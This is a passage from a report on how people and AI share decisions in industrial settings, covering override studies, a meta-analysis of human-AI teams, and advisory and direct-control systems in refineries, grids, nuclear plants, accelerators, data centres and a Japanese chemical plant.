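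The company's overall loss is therefore a poor guide to whether it should allow overrides. Accepting overrides for new products and ignoring them for old ones would probably have outperformed both arrangements in the trial. Kesavan and Kushwaha suggest going further by having buyers choose which products to stock and the algorithm distribute them among the stores. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports a similar pattern in a large retailer's records. Managers improved the forecasts when past data were scarce or conditions were uncertain, but made them worse when responding to pressure from other people or to badly designed incentives.

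A plant could make the same kind of distinction. An operator's override should carry more weight on the first day of a new product than on the two-hundredth day of an old one, even if the operator feels equally sure on both days.

### Packers who chose a bigger box

At Alibaba's warehouses in China, packers follow instructions from an algorithm on which box to use and in what order to put the items in. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages, usually by taking a larger box. This slowed packing and used more packaging.

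Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons why packers override the algorithm. Sometimes the packer has information the algorithm lacks and can find a better solution. For instance, a packer might notice that an item is fragile and needs padding. In other cases the instructions are too awkward to follow exactly, or the packer doesn't care to. Ten items may fit into a small box in only one arrangement, and using a larger box saves the trouble of finding it. An override log would record both cases the same way, although the first shows a gap in the algorithm's data and the second shows that its plan is hard to carry out.

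Sun and colleagues trained a second program to predict which packages would lead a packer to switch boxes, and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance rather than trying to make packers more obedient. They tested this on 782,360 packages and 757 workers over two weeks in 2018, assigning orders at random to the old or the new algorithm. Among the packages targeted for adjustment, the share that packers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 per cent.

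The time saved makes this a real improvement. The fall in overrides alone would have been weak evidence, because an algorithm can always lower its override rate by recommending what people would have done anyway.

### A hundred experiments compared

The Siemens workers who saw only a score did worse than the AI alone, and so did the car-parts buyers. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reports that this is the usual result when the AI is better than the person. The survey, which Wilson and colleagues relied on in their criticism of "human in the loop", combines 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together.

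The survey expresses each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. If inspectors' scores typically varied by 10 points, a g of −0.23 would put the pair 2.3 points below the comparison. The experiments yielded 370 such figures.

| Comparison | Number of effect sizes | Average g |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | 370 | +0.64 |
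| Pair against the better of the two | 370 | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | 121 | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | 249 | −0.54 |
| The same, for decisions | 336 | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating text or other content | 34 | +0.19 (not significant) |

AI usually helped people, but a person and an AI together usually did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favour studies in which AI helps people, so the estimated benefit may be somewhat inflated. They found no signs of such bias in the comparison with the better of the two.

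They explain the third and fourth rows by arguing that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In an experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. With the same screen layout and an equally accurate AI, people asked to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, less than the 73 per cent they would have scored by always agreeing with it.

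Little of this evidence is industrial. The survey did not classify its experiments by sector. The participants it mentions include doctors, students and people doing small online jobs, and its main reference list has one plainly industrial title, on maintaining renewable energy systems. The closest match to plant work may be the 24 effect sizes from tasks based on numbers, since operators mostly read measurements. On those tasks, people working with AI did far worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, with an average g of −1.08, while on images they did about as well. But 24 effect sizes are few, and reading a list of numbers in an online experiment is very different from reading a level trend that an operator has watched for years. Results also varied widely between experiments, and the survey could only partly explain why.

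Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to how the pair performed. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reaches a similar view in its review of earlier research, and adds that both can increase overreliance. The Siemens result seems to contradict this, but the survey averaged over many kinds of explanation, and some are easier to check than others. An inspector can check a highlighted patch of a circuit board in seconds, but a list of the factors that most influenced a forecast doesn't tell an operator whether the forecast is right. This difference is another reason to show the inlet valve's trend beside a recommended set point.

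Dividing the task between the person and the AI may work better than having both do all of it. Only three of the 106 experiments divided it. In one, the AI classified the images on which its estimated accuracy was higher than the person's, and the person classified the rest. Together they reached 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 67 per cent for people alone and 75 per cent for the AI alone. The Siemens figures suggest that inspection could be divided in a similar way. If the factory had retested every board the AI flagged and had people search only the others, it would have caught nearly all 28 defects, but would also have retested at least three good boards. This assumes that people search as carefully when they see only boards the AI has passed, which nobody tested.

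### Newer models and newer experiments

All these results describe older AI. The packing trial dates from 2018, the Siemens experiment from 2021, and the survey ends before most of today's models existed. In the survey, giving a person the final say lowered performance on tasks where the AI was better than the person, and there will be more such tasks as AI improves. The habits of the people giving approval may change more slowly, and several experiments from 2025 examine them.

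Rejecting advice usually takes more work than accepting it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions for labelling data. Requiring people to correct the errors they flagged made them less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions. A plant risks the same effect if accepting advice takes one click but rejecting it requires the operator to enter a reason. The reason is useful to engineers, but collecting it at the end of the shift would be safer.

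Being watched can also change how much people rely on AI advice. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers received advice from an AI that was right 85 per cent of the time. All of them improved, but only 24.7 per cent reached the AI's accuracy, and that share fell to 18.5 per cent when a personnel specialist could see how much they relied on it. These workers apparently didn't want to look dependent on a machine. In a control room where managers expect operators to follow the software, being watched could just as easily make them rely on it more. Rewards can also affect reliance. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reduced overreliance among 180 people by changing what it rewarded, but warns that badly chosen rewards can make decisions worse.

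None of these three was a test on a factory floor. Several newer industrial studies concern real equipment or realistic tasks but don't measure whether workers make better decisions. In *Intelligent Manufacturing Support* (2025), three employees at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States rated a language model's answers to six questions about equipment. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests how well language models choose an inspection or repair after a fault rule is triggered, with no technician involved.

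*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) returns to the Siemens circuit boards and adds a paragraph, written by a language model, that explains the heatmap. The study measures how well people feel they understand the AI and how much they trust it. Neither measure shows whether people catch its mistakes. The paragraph for the circuit board also quotes the accuracy gains from the original experiment, which gives the reader a reason to trust heatmaps in general but no information about the board on the screen.

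Experts gave more useful feedback on scheduling software in *Optimizing Fairness in Production Planning* (2025), where they assessed plans that assigned orders and workers to production lines. They pointed out that finishing an order early can be a disadvantage, because the company has to store the goods until they ship. The software penalised only lateness. In one plan, a job could have started up to a day later without changing the software's overall score. A planner who overrode that schedule to start the job later would have accounted for a storage cost that the score left out.

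### From separate decisions to a running process

Inspection, packing and stock decisions differ from control of a continuous process. A mistake on one board doesn't affect the next, but every decision about the tank changes the conditions for the one after it. Inspectors can also take a board back out of the wrong bin, and a store can restock a part. On the tank, approving a higher set point is too late once the batch has begun. In a process, when someone corrects an error can matter as much as whether they correct it, and balanced accuracy doesn't measure that timing.

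The inspectors also had good evidence of their own. Senoner and colleagues mention dust and changes in lighting as causes of AI mistakes, and a person can often recognise a speck of dust. The Siemens workers' success in catching wrong advice is therefore weak evidence of how well people would catch common-cause failures such as the tank's stuck level sensor.

The demands on attention also differ. At five seconds a board, the Siemens workers finished their task in about 17 minutes, whereas a control-room operator may get one recommendation an hour through a twelve-hour shift. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching a quiet display therefore hardly applied at Siemens, but it would in a control room.

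Averages are a poor guide to the value of overrides when a few errors do most of the harm. The car-parts retailer could add up a year's profits and conclude that overrides had reduced them by 5.77 per cent. A chemical plant might lose a similar share to cautious operators every year for ten years, then recover it all when one of them prevents an overflow. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that people may be worth including, even if they lower average accuracy, when they reduce rare and very costly errors. It is hard to test whether they do, because a plant can't ignore a random half of its operators' objections.

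Some plant decisions resemble those in the experiments, such as camera inspection, the order of next week's maintenance jobs and the choice of spare parts. These leave time for a second look, and a company can compare two ways of making them without endangering anyone. The parts retailer's method would suit them well. For set points on a live process, it is safer to record each override and later run the rejected advice through a simulation, though the result then depends on the simulation's accuracy.

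## Deployed systems that advise while people decide

Software that only advises suits maintenance because a worn bearing, for example, usually gives days or weeks of warning, and a technician has to replace it by hand anyway. Advisory systems also run in refineries, power-grid control rooms, nuclear plants and particle accelerators, where people may have twelve minutes or a whole evening to decide.

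### From a vibration reading to a work order

Suppose a pump fills the invented tank, and a sensor on the pump's motor measures vibration. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how process plants turn such readings into repairs, drawing partly on interviews with analysts in northern Sweden. The table applies that description to the pump and adds the repair itself.

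| Step | Who does it | Human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| A vibration recording goes to a database, on schedule or because it looks unusual | Machine | None |
| Software measures the vibration at frequencies typical of a damaged bearing | Machine | None |
| Software compares the result with a limit and raises an alarm | Machine | An analyst chose the limit for this pump earlier |
| An analyst opens the recordings | Person | Is the bearing damaged, or is a cable loose? |
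| The analyst looks up similar past cases | Person | How bad is the damage, and how long will the pump last? |
| The analyst writes a note and a work order | Person | What should the technician do? |
| A planner chooses a date | Person | Stop the pump now or wait for the next planned stop? |
| A technician opens the motor | Person | Does the bearing match the diagnosis? |

People make every decision after the alarm, but the analyst's earlier choice of limit determines which recordings anyone looks at, because there are too many to check by hand.

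According to Löwenmark and colleagues, such systems typically detect faults reliably, but fewer than 20 per cent of their alarms are informative. An analyst who gets 50 alarms a week and spends 15 minutes on each would spend 12.5 hours a week on alarms, more than 10 of them on uninformative ones. Faulty cables and sensors cause some of these uninformative alarms. Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms when faults are rare, so the low share does not necessarily mean that the software is poor.

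Faults the software misses are harder to count. Löwenmark and colleagues know of no public industrial dataset that reliably labels how faults developed. A plant could roughly count missed faults from its own records by listing every unplanned pump repair and checking whether an alarm came first.

*From PREVENTion to REACTion* (2025) shows how much a failure predictor's results depend on its alert threshold. The study tested a predictor on ship systems from the Italian shipbuilder Fincantieri, with thresholds from 1.5 to 10.5. When the threshold was too low, the predictor gave many false alarms, and at some settings that were too high, it predicted no failures at all. Thresholds of 7.5 to 9 worked well, but finding them required data from past failures, which a plant may not have for a new pump.

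The contents of an alert also matter. *Machine Learning in High Volume Media Manufacturing* (2024) describes a factory where software emails engineers when it estimates the probability of a valve leak at above 85 per cent. The email names the machine and includes its pressure curves, so an expert can judge the evidence. A dashboard shows the number of probable leaks caught in the past seven days. That number is based on the model's predictions, so it would rise if the model got worse and raised more false alerts.

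Language models now help with the middle rows of the table. Löwenmark and colleagues built an assistant that can search old recordings, notes and work orders to answer questions such as which bearing faults have worsened most since last week. It bases maintenance advice on similar past cases and has no reliable model of how the damage will grow. The evidence for it is preliminary and comes from a trial with one experienced analyst.

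*Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (2026) tested a product called Condition Insight inside a company's maintenance software. The product shows its observations at the top of the screen and its recommendations below. It also lists gaps in the data, which were common. A planner who sees that nobody has inspected a pump for a year can order an inspection before ordering a repair.

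### Twelve minutes before the alarm

Refinery operators have much less time. At its Port Arthur refinery in Texas, TotalEnergies has tried an AI assistant from Honeywell on a delayed coker, a unit that breaks down heavy oil at high temperature. The assistant forecasts trouble, and the operators decide how to respond. Honeywell (2025) reports that the assistant forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before an alarm. On the tank, the operator has ten minutes between the high-level alarm and the interlock acting, so a warning 12 minutes before the alarm would more than double the time to respond.

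The pilot began with steam disturbances in May 2025 and added guidance on alarms in January 2026, according to Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery*. A second Control Global article, *Honeywell's predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies*, reports that information about severe weather, equipment failures in connected units and maintenance in progress could improve some of the forecasts. Operators often know about all three. An operator who has just heard that a maintenance crew is working nearby can discount a forecast made without that information.

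Five correct forecasts are hard to interpret without the number of misses and false alerts. Both of the hypothetical plants below could report five correct forecasts.

| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Events forecast correctly | 5 | 5 |
| Events missed | 1 | 20 |
| False alerts | 2 | 95 |
| Share of events caught | 83% | 20% |
| Share of alerts that were right | 71% | 5% |

These figures also don't show what the operators did. If they ignored four of the five correct forecasts, the system prevented at most one event. When operators act on a forecast and no alarm follows, it is hard to tell whether they prevented an event or responded to a false alert. A plant can avoid this problem by running the software for a few months without showing anyone its forecasts, then comparing them with what happened. Once operators can see the forecasts, the plant still needs a log of which advice they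 accept and reject.

The same figures would help in judging a newer product from ControlRooms. *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, a September 2026 company announcement on Chemical Online, describes four AI agents. One detects unusual behaviour across thousands of instruments, one suggests remedies, one records operators' spoken or typed observations, and one drafts the summary for the next shift. None of these jobs involves changing a set point. The company says the product is live at more than 30 plants and gives figures for money earned, but none for missed faults or rejected advice.

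ControlRooms also says that every alert, operator interaction and resolution makes the agents smarter. That could be true if technicians confirm the cause of each problem. If the agents learn from advice that operators merely accepted, they could drift towards whatever tired people approve, a risk Mitchell and colleagues described.

Developers can plan from the start to measure whether an assistant's advice is correct. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025), written for a particle detector at CERN, includes measures of how often the assistant's recommendations are correct, how fast it is, and how it affects operators' workload and trust.

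### The evening before at TenneT

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, uses an advisory tool called GridOptions to prevent overloaded lines. Operators can often relieve a line by opening a switch inside a substation, which splits the connections there and sends power along different routes. This avoids paying a power station to change its output, but choosing which switches to open is difficult because there are so many combinations.

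*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the tool's first version, which covers nine substations in part of the 110-kilovolt grid and uses forecasts of supply and demand for the next day. Operators plan the evening before, so they can wait about an hour for the results.

The screen has a row for each strategy, which is a plan of switch positions for the whole day. Each row shows the highest line loading at each time step, both with everything working and if any one element failed. Yellow or red marks loadings that pass a warning level. Operators can open the details of individual lines and substations. They make every decision and carry it out themselves, including giving switching instructions by telephone.

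A person chooses the strategy because the goals conflict. The strategy with the lowest line loading may need many switching operations, while a simpler one leaves the grid closer to its limits. GridOptions can calculate both, but the operator must judge how much extra switching a given safety margin is worth. The operator may also have information that arrived after the program ran.

Viebahn and colleagues found that a new set of strategies every day could overload operators, who must understand an unfamiliar strategy thoroughly before using it. The first deployment therefore calculates line loadings every day for the same short list of strategies. The team updates the list about once a month, after reviewing new strategies with the operators. This avoids overloading operators' attention, as advice every five minutes would, but on an unusual day the best strategy may be missing from the list.

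In calculations based on forecasts, even fairly simple strategies often cut the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent. Viebahn and colleagues suggest also checking strategies against real-time data. To find out how much the advice helps, TenneT would need to compare the strategies operators chose with those they would have chosen without it.

A separate study, *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025), tested the tool's usability with all eight of its users, who were senior operators. Four completed every task without help, and none failed. Three later worked with the tool freely and rated their workload at zero out of 100. Average trust among the eight was 69 out of 100.

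These are good results for a screen, but the researchers never gave the operators poor advice, so they could not measure automation bias. In the recordings, operators sometimes skipped the drawing of the exact switching actions because they already knew them. This is harmless while the list stays the same, but they could miss a mistake after a monthly update.

A report published by NESO, the British grid operator, concludes that existing tools for choosing switch positions are too slow for decisions during the day and have interfaces too basic for control rooms. In *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a design project with TenneT, Koster (2025) criticises current tools as one-directional and wants operators and AI to work out remedies together.

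Language models have so far entered grid work in tasks further from live control. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) presents a first step in which agents turn an engineer's request into simulations and summarise the results. A wrong command there spoils the study without affecting the power supply.

Grid companies do automate some decisions. The Swiss operator, Swissgrid, has an AI tool that selects and activates balancing power by itself, while operators regularly check the results (Swissgrid, 2026). The tool always takes the most economical offers, a goal that is much easier to specify than the trade-offs at TenneT.

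### Documents and pumps at nuclear plants

Pacific Gas and Electric uses Atomic Canyon's Neutron Enterprise at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. It is the first generative AI installed on site at an American nuclear plant. It helps workers find their way through technical documents, according to The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence Is Being Used* (2025), but does not touch the reactor's controls.

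Collecting the documents for one valve repair would typically have taken staff about 180 days, but they could do it in 40 with Neutron, a manager named Zawalick told Business Insider (2026). This is the user's own estimate, and it covers only speed. A missed document could matter more than a late one, because an engineer who doesn't know about a restriction may approve the wrong part. A useful test would be to run the software on old repairs for which staff had already assembled the complete file, and count the documents it missed.

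Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reported that Atomic Canyon and industry groups offered a related assistant, NIVA, to the whole US nuclear fleet in August 2026. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, NIVA searches the industry's shared knowledge, while Neutron draws on a station's own procedures, maintenance history and licensing records.

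Equipment diagnosis has only reached the demonstration stage. Walker, Lin and colleagues (2024) developed the program VIPER with the owner of the Salem and Hope Creek plants in New Jersey, and describe it in *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance*. VIPER uses data such as motor temperatures to diagnose problems in the system that pumps cooling water. Several models can vote on the diagnosis. The screen shows which readings influenced the result and how they compare with past readings. A language model answers questions about the diagnosis and related work orders.

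VIPER also displays the operating log beside the trends. A sudden change in a pump's readings may mean only that someone switched the pump off, and the vibration sensor cannot show whether that was deliberate. Walker and colleagues asked nuclear staff about the screen's usability and what they would need to see before trusting a recommendation. Their answers improved the design but do not show whether staff would reject a wrong diagnosis.

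In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), a language model processed 31 live measurements at once from an experimental rig. It correctly concluded that power was zero because the control rods were fully inserted, not because equipment was broken. It also suggested moving the rods in steps of 5 per cent, with a 30-second pause after each. The rig is not a power station, and a few good answers can't establish how often the model would be wrong.

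Nuclear plants also have a legal reason to keep people responsible, because US rules require them to test certain pumps and valves while in service. In a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Godbole, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how sensors and machine learning might help meet that requirement. A plant can't drop a required test just because its software classifies the pump as healthy. The method is still under study. Slides published by the NRC (2026) list five reports on condition monitoring since October 2024, the latest on matching the requirements to the risk.

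### Which agents can write to an accelerator

Fermilab, a particle-physics laboratory near Chicago, runs its accelerators from one control system with more than 500,000 devices, set points and readings. *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex* (Miceli, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2026) describes what the laboratory must change before it can use AI routinely. Most of the laboratory's automation is at Level 1 or below, on a scale from 0, which needs constant human involvement, to 4, which needs very little. Level 1 includes PID loops and scripts that tune equipment towards a chosen target. The laboratory detects abnormal behaviour mostly with fixed warning and alarm limits.

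Experts remain necessary because conditions often drift outside the range a controller can handle. An expert then comes to the control room, scans the beam, analyses the measurements and enters new settings. Much of this skill exists only in the experts' heads, and Miceli and colleagues say it must be written down before software can take over more of the work.

Fermilab also has at least five ways of recording when a measurement was taken. Without knowing how the clocks differ, neither a person nor an AI can be sure whether a magnet's current changed before or after the beam moved. About 30,000 of the devices and readings are accessible only through electronics designed more than 50 years ago. The old control system will keep running beside its replacement until engineers have upgraded every area, according to *Accelerator Complex Evolution at Fermilab* (2026).

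Miceli and colleagues expect AI to help first with predicting failures and spotting anomalies in supporting equipment such as cooling and vacuum systems. They want staff to treat everything a language model produces as a suggestion that needs human oversight and testing. Each automated function would have two named owners, and operators could pause an AI model from a monitoring screen. The plan is sensible but has no operating results yet.

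Other accelerators already let language-model agents change settings. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) draws on agents at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility near Chicago. *Lightfall* (2026) describes control software for beamlines, the stations where scientists use such X-rays. The table compares these agents with the read-only ones and includes the Accelerator Assistant at the Advanced Light Source in California.

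| Language-model system | What it reads | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance assistant of Löwenmark and colleagues | Recordings, notes, work orders | Nothing in the process |
| Neutron at Diablo Canyon | Technical documents | Nothing in the process |
| Grid-study agents | Grid models | Simulations |
| Lightfall's agent | Beamline devices and data | Devices, through the same software layer as the operator's screen |
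| Advanced Photon Source agents | Instrument data, logbooks | Instruments, within the limits of their tools |
| Accelerator Assistant | Archived and live readings | Machine settings, after an operator approves |

Du and colleagues recommend building tools that reject dangerous commands, rather than relying on the agent to respect physical limits, and letting an operator override the agent immediately. They also recommend logging every command and its result, and asking the operator to confirm any action that changes an instrument's state. They warn that the agent should not treat an approval it remembers as still current. An operator may have allowed a motor to move on Monday, but on Tuesday someone could be working beside it.

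The Accelerator Assistant is an example of such approval in practice. Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility*, asked it to move a set of magnets through their range while measuring the beam. It found the right channels in a database of about 10,000 key variables, wrote a plan and the code, ran the experiment and plotted the results. Preparation took a few minutes instead of several hours, and the measurements took about an hour. The system saved the code, results and logs.

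An operator has to approve any code that changes the machine, because a mistake that interrupts the beam can set dozens of experiments back by at least 30 minutes, and possibly hours. But the approval covers a whole script. The script in the demonstration moved each device through 30 positions in one direction and then back again, without separate approval for each move. The operator was in the loop when approving the script and, for the hour that followed, at best on the loop, able to watch and intervene.

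The check therefore depends on how well the operator reads the code beforehand. A wrong unit in one line could affect every later move, although software limits on the settings would catch some of these errors. Hellert and colleagues describe one successful demonstration but do not say how many plans operators corrected or refused. That number would show whether operators were finding mistakes or only pressing "approve".

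## Deployed systems that control equipment directly

From 2016, an AI recommended how to run the cooling equipment at Google's data centres, and operators carried out the recommendations themselves. The operators learned some useful practices this way, but told Google that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. Google then let the AI control the equipment directly. The Japanese company ENEOS later moved from AI advice to direct AI control at a chemical plant. Mining companies run more than a thousand haul trucks without drivers.

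### Google's data centres

Pumps, chillers and cooling towers remove the heat that a data centre's computers produce. The best settings for this equipment depend on the weather, the computing load and each other. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained neural networks on records from thousands of sensors to predict how efficiently a data centre would run. Other networks predicted its temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the software could check whether a recommendation would take the data centre outside its limits.

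In a test at one live data centre, the recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by 40 per cent. The saving was a much smaller share of the building's total electricity use. Evans and Gao report a 15 per cent cut in the overhead, which is all the electricity the building uses beyond what its computers need. If the overhead were 12 units for every 100 that the computers use (an invented figure), the saving would be 1.8 units out of 112, or about 1.6 per cent.

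*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system that replaced the recommendations. Every five minutes, it sends readings from thousands of sensors to neural networks in the cloud, which predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The software picks the combination with the lowest predicted use among those that meet its safety limits. The data centre's own control system then checks this choice and carries it out. An operator could not reasonably enter new settings by hand every five minutes.

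Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. The table shows what each might do if a similar AI chose set points for the invented tank, within limits of 50 and 75.

| Safeguard | On the tank |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | The AI discards set points whose effect it cannot predict with confidence |
| Two-layer verification | The AI and the DCS each check that the set point is between 50 and 75 |
| Continuous monitoring | Software checks that the AI's control is not breaking a safety limit |
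| Automatic failover | If it does break one, the set point returns to 60 |
| Smooth transfer | The set point moves back to 60 gradually, not in one jump |
| Constant communication | The plant notices if its link to the cloud fails |
| Rules as a backup | The PID loop runs the tank without the AI |
| Human override | The operator's set point replaces the AI's |

These safeguards protect better against bad decisions than against bad measurements. A stuck level sensor, for example, would give both the AI and the DCS a wrong reading.

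Energy savings under direct control grew from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the growth to more training data, but they compare the AI with the data centres' earlier performance, so changes in weather, equipment or software over those months could also have contributed. The 30 per cent is not directly comparable with the 40 per cent from 2016, which was a reduction in total cooling energy at one test site. The 30 per cent is an average reduction in energy per unit of cooling across several data centres. Google had also kept the direct controller within narrower limits, accepting smaller savings in return for safety.

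One operator, Dan Fuenffinger, was amazed that the AI learned to use winter weather to make the water colder than normal, which saved energy. The AI's freedom to act in ways nobody expected is also a reason to set limits on what it can do.

The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that comparable prediction models later went into service in very large data centres, where they adjust cooling set points and detect unreasonable operating conditions. Researchers disagree about what kind of AI Google used. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it may have been a form of predictive control. The distinction matters to anyone who cites Google as proof that reinforcement learning works in industry, but it makes little difference to an operator, because the output goes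 to the equipment without approval either way.

### Alternate days in two buildings

Two later experiments by DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building controls, provide better evidence on savings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an AI that ran the chillers of a university campus and of a commercial building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The algorithm is similar to the one in Google's data centres, but it had to coordinate several chillers and adjust to demand that changed as people came and went.

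Every five minutes, the AI considered about 100,000 combinations of set points and on/off commands. Several neural networks, trained on the same data from different starting points, predicted the results of each one. If the networks disagreed widely, the AI treated the prediction as uncertain. It kept a combination only if

predicted value + α × spread ≤ limit,

where the spread measures the disagreement and α sets how cautious the AI should be. Suppose the water must stay at or below 45 degrees Fahrenheit and α is 1. A combination with a predicted temperature of 44 and a spread of 0.8 passes, because the total is 44.8. One with the same prediction and a spread of 1.5 fails. From the combinations that passed, the AI usually chose the one with the lowest energy use, adding a similar allowance for uncertainty. Occasionally it tried one whose energy use was less certain, in order to learn from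 the result.

The AI and Trane's existing controller ran each site on alternate days for three months. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after each handover, so that one controller's effects would not skew the other's results, and compared the two controllers over hours when outdoor temperature and cooling demand were similar. The AI used 13 per cent less energy in the commercial building and 9 per cent less on the campus, and it stayed within the comfort and equipment limits about as often as the existing controller.

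This comparison is much fairer than Google's, and engineers had tuned the existing controller beforehand, which made it harder to beat. However, both experiments took place in the months between warm and cool weather. The AI's savings were largest when the weather was cool and demand was low. On hot days, the chillers ran close to full capacity and left the AI fewer choices, so savings over a whole summer could be smaller.

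The experiments also show how much work people do before such a system can run. The AI had to obey 59 limits on its actions and 24 on their results. Facility managers could easily tell whether something was wrong in a given situation, but they had never had to write down every rule in advance. Some combinations of rules left the AI with no permitted action. Others were so strict that the existing controller broke them too, and the team had to work out with Trane which ones the building needed.

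The past records covered less than a year and contained little variety, because the existing controller had followed fixed rules and often did the same thing. Models trained on these records often predicted energy use from the conditions alone, without using the actions. Such a model can be accurate on past data but useless for choosing an action. The same would happen on the tank if operators had kept the level at 60 for years, since the historian would have no record of what happens at 75. Luo and colleagues caught the problem by using the model to predict the effect of moving a set point by half a degree and comparing the prediction with what engineers expected.

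Sensor errors also caused problems. When only one chiller was running, its outlet temperature should have matched the temperature in the shared pipe it fed, but the two readings sometimes differed. The AI learned to allow for some of this error. But when technicians recalibrated a sensor, its readings jumped, and the AI had to adapt even though the building had not changed.

### A butadiene tower in Japan

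ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, at its plant in Yokkaichi, where a distillation tower separates it from similar chemicals. Operators adjusted two of the tower's valves by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, which reduces the need for steam. The company had tried and failed to automate the valves with its distributed control system and advanced process control. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* explains that ENEOS chose the tower for reinforcement learning because those attempts had failed, and that it did not want to replace conventional controllers that worked well.

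The project with Yokogawa, a maker of control systems, began in August 2020. Engineers built a simulator from plant data and trained the AI in it with reinforcement learning. They then checked the AI's behaviour against what they knew about the process. If they couldn't explain an action, or the energy benefit was unclear, they trained the model further.

For the next six months, the AI recommended valve settings, and operators reviewed them and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. If the AI made recommendations as often as operators had been adjusting the valves, it would have made about 17,500, enough to reveal even fairly rare mistakes. The number of recommendations that operators rejected would be one of the most useful figures ENEOS could publish.

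The AI took direct control on 17 January 2022 and ran the valves continuously for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product outside its specification. A revised model started in April, after a maintenance shutdown. Over the following year, it handled a seasonal temperature range of about 40°C and daily changes in the raw material, and used about 40 per cent less steam than manual control. It has been in routine use for more than four years.

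The AI can move the valves only within fixed rules. The plant's alarms and interlocks remain active, and operators can stop the AI and return to conventional control. ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". This is the right arrangement, but the fallback is weaker than it sounds because it depends on a manual skill that, if Bainbridge is right, fades without practice. Before the AI, conventional control of this tower meant a person adjusting two valves every 15 minutes, and an operator who joined in 2023 may never have done that for a whole shift. Google's fallback, by contrast, is a set of automatic rules.

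Yokogawa, the supplier, sponsored Control Global's article on the project and published the other main account, *"A world's first" is now routine*, itself. Neither explains how the steam comparison allowed for differences in weather or output. Weather alone is unlikely to explain a 40 per cent reduction, but part of it may come from comparing the AI with operators who had many other things to do. Plant staff told Yokogawa that the AI can operate both valves at once, which a person cannot do. If so, much of the AI's advantage may come from constant attention rather than better judgement.

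### Borouge's proof of concept

ENEOS and Google each automated a well-defined task. Borouge, a plastics maker in Abu Dhabi, is working with Honeywell on a broader system that would handle abnormal situations across a petrochemical control room. The two companies announced a successful proof of concept in January 2026. The table separates what they have shown from what they expect.

| Statement | Status |
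|---|---|
| The AI ran in a live production environment at the Ruwais complex | Shown |
| Efficiency up by as much as 20%, downtime down 20%, operating costs down by as much as 15% | Estimated potential |
| An AI-driven control room for full-scale operation | Under development |
| Use across Ruwais and Borouge's other sites | Under assessment |
| $100 million in value from AI and digital projects by 2027 | Company-wide target |

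The estimates come from the announcement, as Indian Chemical News (2026) reported it, and the target comes from TradeArabia's *Borouge targets $100m in AI-driven value generation by 2027* (2026). Because the estimate is "up to" 20 per cent, the actual gain could be much smaller.

In June, Honeywell introduced Experion Cognition, the product behind the project, and its process automation chief said it "brings autonomous control rooms into production". According to the same announcement, *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (Hydrocarbon Processing, 2026), Borouge plans to "further demonstrate the potential" of the technology, which is a more accurate description of the project's progress. Borouge's chief operating officer also called the project the petrochemical industry's first autonomous operation with AI. That claim holds only at the scale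 of a control room, because an AI had by then been running ENEOS's two valves for over four years.

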